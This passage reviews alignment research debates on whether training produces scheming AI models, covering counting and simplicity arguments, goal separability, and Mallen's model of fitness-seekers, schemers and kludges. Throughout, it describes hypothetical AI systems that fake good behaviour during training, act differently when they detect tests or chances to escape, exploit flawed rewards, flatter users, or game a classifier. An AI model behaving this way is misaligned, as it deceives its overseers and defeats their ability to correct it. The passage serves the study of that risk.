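In comments on the essay, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth argued for a corrected count, over programs or settings of a network's weights, in which simple functions have more ways to be produced. If every program is 100 bits long, a function that needs only 60 bits leaves 40 free, so 2⁴⁰ programs produce it. Only 2²⁰ programs produce a function that needs 80 bits. The simpler function has about a million times as many programs, the same ratio that a prior based on description length would give. This count favours the short rule for addition over a long list of memorised answers, so it doesn't predict overfitting.

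Another commenter applied this to goals. A program that specifies only "the goal is", with the rest filled in at random, is shorter than one that specifies "the goal is helpfulness". In the example with a million concepts, the intended goal and each possible schemer goal have a weight of about one in a million, but the million schemer goals together have a weight of about one. This again gives schemers an advantage of about 20 bits, minus the penalty for their extra reasoning. On this view, the counting and simplicity arguments are two descriptions of the same advantage, so they are not independent evidence.

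The size of the advantage also depends on how many goals are suitable. If only one concept in 1,000 would make a long-term goal ambitious enough to motivate scheming, the advantage falls from 20 bits to about 10.

One critic replied by asking what counting possibilities adds once each has been given a weight. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess at a coin's bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 60 per cent. The critic also pointed to the coin-seeking agent, which learned to find the coin after only a small share of its training levels placed it randomly, although many stranger rules would also have fitted those levels. A defender of counting answered that even among generalisations with low training loss and high prior weight, most would not do what people want. The critic objected that the same claim seems to imply that today's image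 classifiers and language assistants should not work, although they do.

The comparison with overfitting does not refute the corrected argument, but the argument depends on estimates of the weights. When an assistant answers new questions well, that is evidence that training can favour useful behaviour. It is weaker evidence about whether the assistant is a schemer, because a schemer would also answer well for as long as that served its purpose.

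### Do networks favour scheming?

Belrose and Pope make a similar comparison with the simplicity argument. They say it would also predict overfitting, because an overfitting network could give the same answer to every new case, which is simpler than giving a different correct answer to each. The comparison fails if simplicity is measured by description length, because a network that fits the 992 addition problems and gives a constant answer elsewhere has to store the 992 answers. That takes about 14,200 bits if they can't be compressed, and the rule for addition is much shorter. A schemer doesn't have to memorise its good behaviour, because it can work out what to do from its goal and its understanding of training.

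Belrose and Pope also object that "simple" is ambiguous. If it refers to description length in a language that gives likely hypotheses short names, calling schemers simple restates that they are likely. Any other meaning needs evidence about how networks learn, and they think this evidence counts against scheming. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour completely in response to subtle signs that it can escape. Belrose and Pope also describe deep networks as collections of shallower ones, in which long chains of reasoning would be hard to implement.

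This evidence is relevant but indirect. The bias towards gradual change depends on how a network represents its input, and pretraining changes that representation. If a model already had an internal feature for "this is a test", behaving differently when that feature was active might be simple for the model, even if the signs of a test were subtle in the text. Long chains of reasoning are also easier for a system that can write down intermediate steps, although people may then be able to read those steps.

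Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming arising by itself at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their criticism of counting arguments doesn't support such a low figure, because rejecting an argument for expecting schemers isn't evidence against them. The estimate has to rest on their claims about networks' biases, which these replies make less certain.

One commenter argued that the choice of prior explains part of the disagreement. Solomonoff's prior ignores how long a program takes to run, so it penalises a schemer's extra reasoning only for the bits needed to describe it. A prior that penalises running time also penalises the schemer for keeping track of both the truth and its cover story. The commenter thought this second penalty was real but possibly tiny. Trained networks can do only a limited amount of computation per step, but we can't infer from that limit how strongly training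 favours using less.

### Is a goal a separate part of a network?

Counting goals makes most sense if a system stores its goal in a separate place, where a different goal could be swapped in and the rest of the system would pursue it equally well. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such systems. They quote Beren Millidge, who argues that full separation is inefficient because the system has to keep information that would matter only for other goals and can't specialise in its current one. Carlsmith also considers the possibility that a system's goals are a mix of habits and local rules that nobody could cleanly separate from its abilities.

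Even an explicit internal objective may not determine what a system does. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital program that generates many operating plans and chooses the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the program has enough plans to choose from, they expect it to find flaws in the classifier. It might pick a plan in which staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They don't expect it to pick a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers, because nothing in the ordinary plans the classifier learned from would lead it to score that plan especially well.

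This example shows that an internal score need not become an ambitious goal in the world. It doesn't rule out that happening in other systems, because the hospital program only scores plans and doesn't predict their effects. A system that chose actions by predicting their consequences might find strategies absent from its training data.

Belrose and Pope prefer to treat goals as descriptions of behaviour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought there had to be a fact about whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Belrose and Pope reply that evolution only had to produce frogs that behaved well in the situations they were likely to meet. That is reasonable for a frog in its usual pond, but if someone filled the pond with black plastic beads, it would matter a great deal whether the frog snapped at them, whatever it was "really" aiming at.

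The experiments with small agents give some support to both sides. Part of the maze agent's network worked a little like a replaceable target, but neither that agent nor the coin agent had one separate goal that controlled everything it did. The argument for very simple goals depends on the goal being more separate than this, so that it can change without altering the rest of the system.

### Different motives for the same behaviour

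Mallen's behavioural selection model is a way to work out which internal patterns lead a system to act in ways that cause training to keep those patterns. It covers any pattern that influences the system's actions, so it doesn't require a separate place for a goal. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen describes three kinds that training would favour. Fitness-seekers aim for reward, or for continued influence over the system's behaviour, as an end in itself. Schemers seek that influence because it would help them reach some other long-term goal. Kludges are collections of proxies that suited the training tasks, such as flattering the user or writing code that passes only the tests in use.

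If all three were perfectly adapted to training, they would behave identically during it, including exploiting any flaws in the reward. Seeing a system exploit a flawed reward is therefore not enough to tell which kind of pattern is responsible. After deployment, they could behave very differently. A capable reward-seeker might find new ways to get reward that nobody had seen in training, while Mallen thinks a kludge would be unlikely to pursue unfamiliar strategies competently.

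If several patterns do equally well, the outcome would depend on the learner's inductive bias, and different measures of simplicity favour different patterns. If each proxy takes 20 bits to name, a kludge of 50 proxies takes 1,000 bits, while a reward-seeker that already has the concept of reward needs only 20. But the reward-seeker has to work out which actions will bring reward in each new situation, and a kludge avoids much of that computation, as in Hubinger and colleagues' example of the child who simply dislikes pain. Gradient descent can also build a kludge one useful habit at a time.

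The small agents behaved more like kludges, since the maze agent mixed two goals and the agents trained on coloured shapes kept some old preferences. But none of them could have understood that it was in training, so the experiments don't show what a system with that understanding would learn.

Mallen acknowledges that the model leaves out changes caused by a system reflecting on its own goals, and says these might be the main cause of AI motivations. Culture and evolution both strongly shape people's motives, and Mallen expects something similar in AI systems once they have better memory, communicate with other copies of themselves and gain some control over their own learning. The inductive biases of training would then influence a system's initial goals, but those goals could change after deployment.
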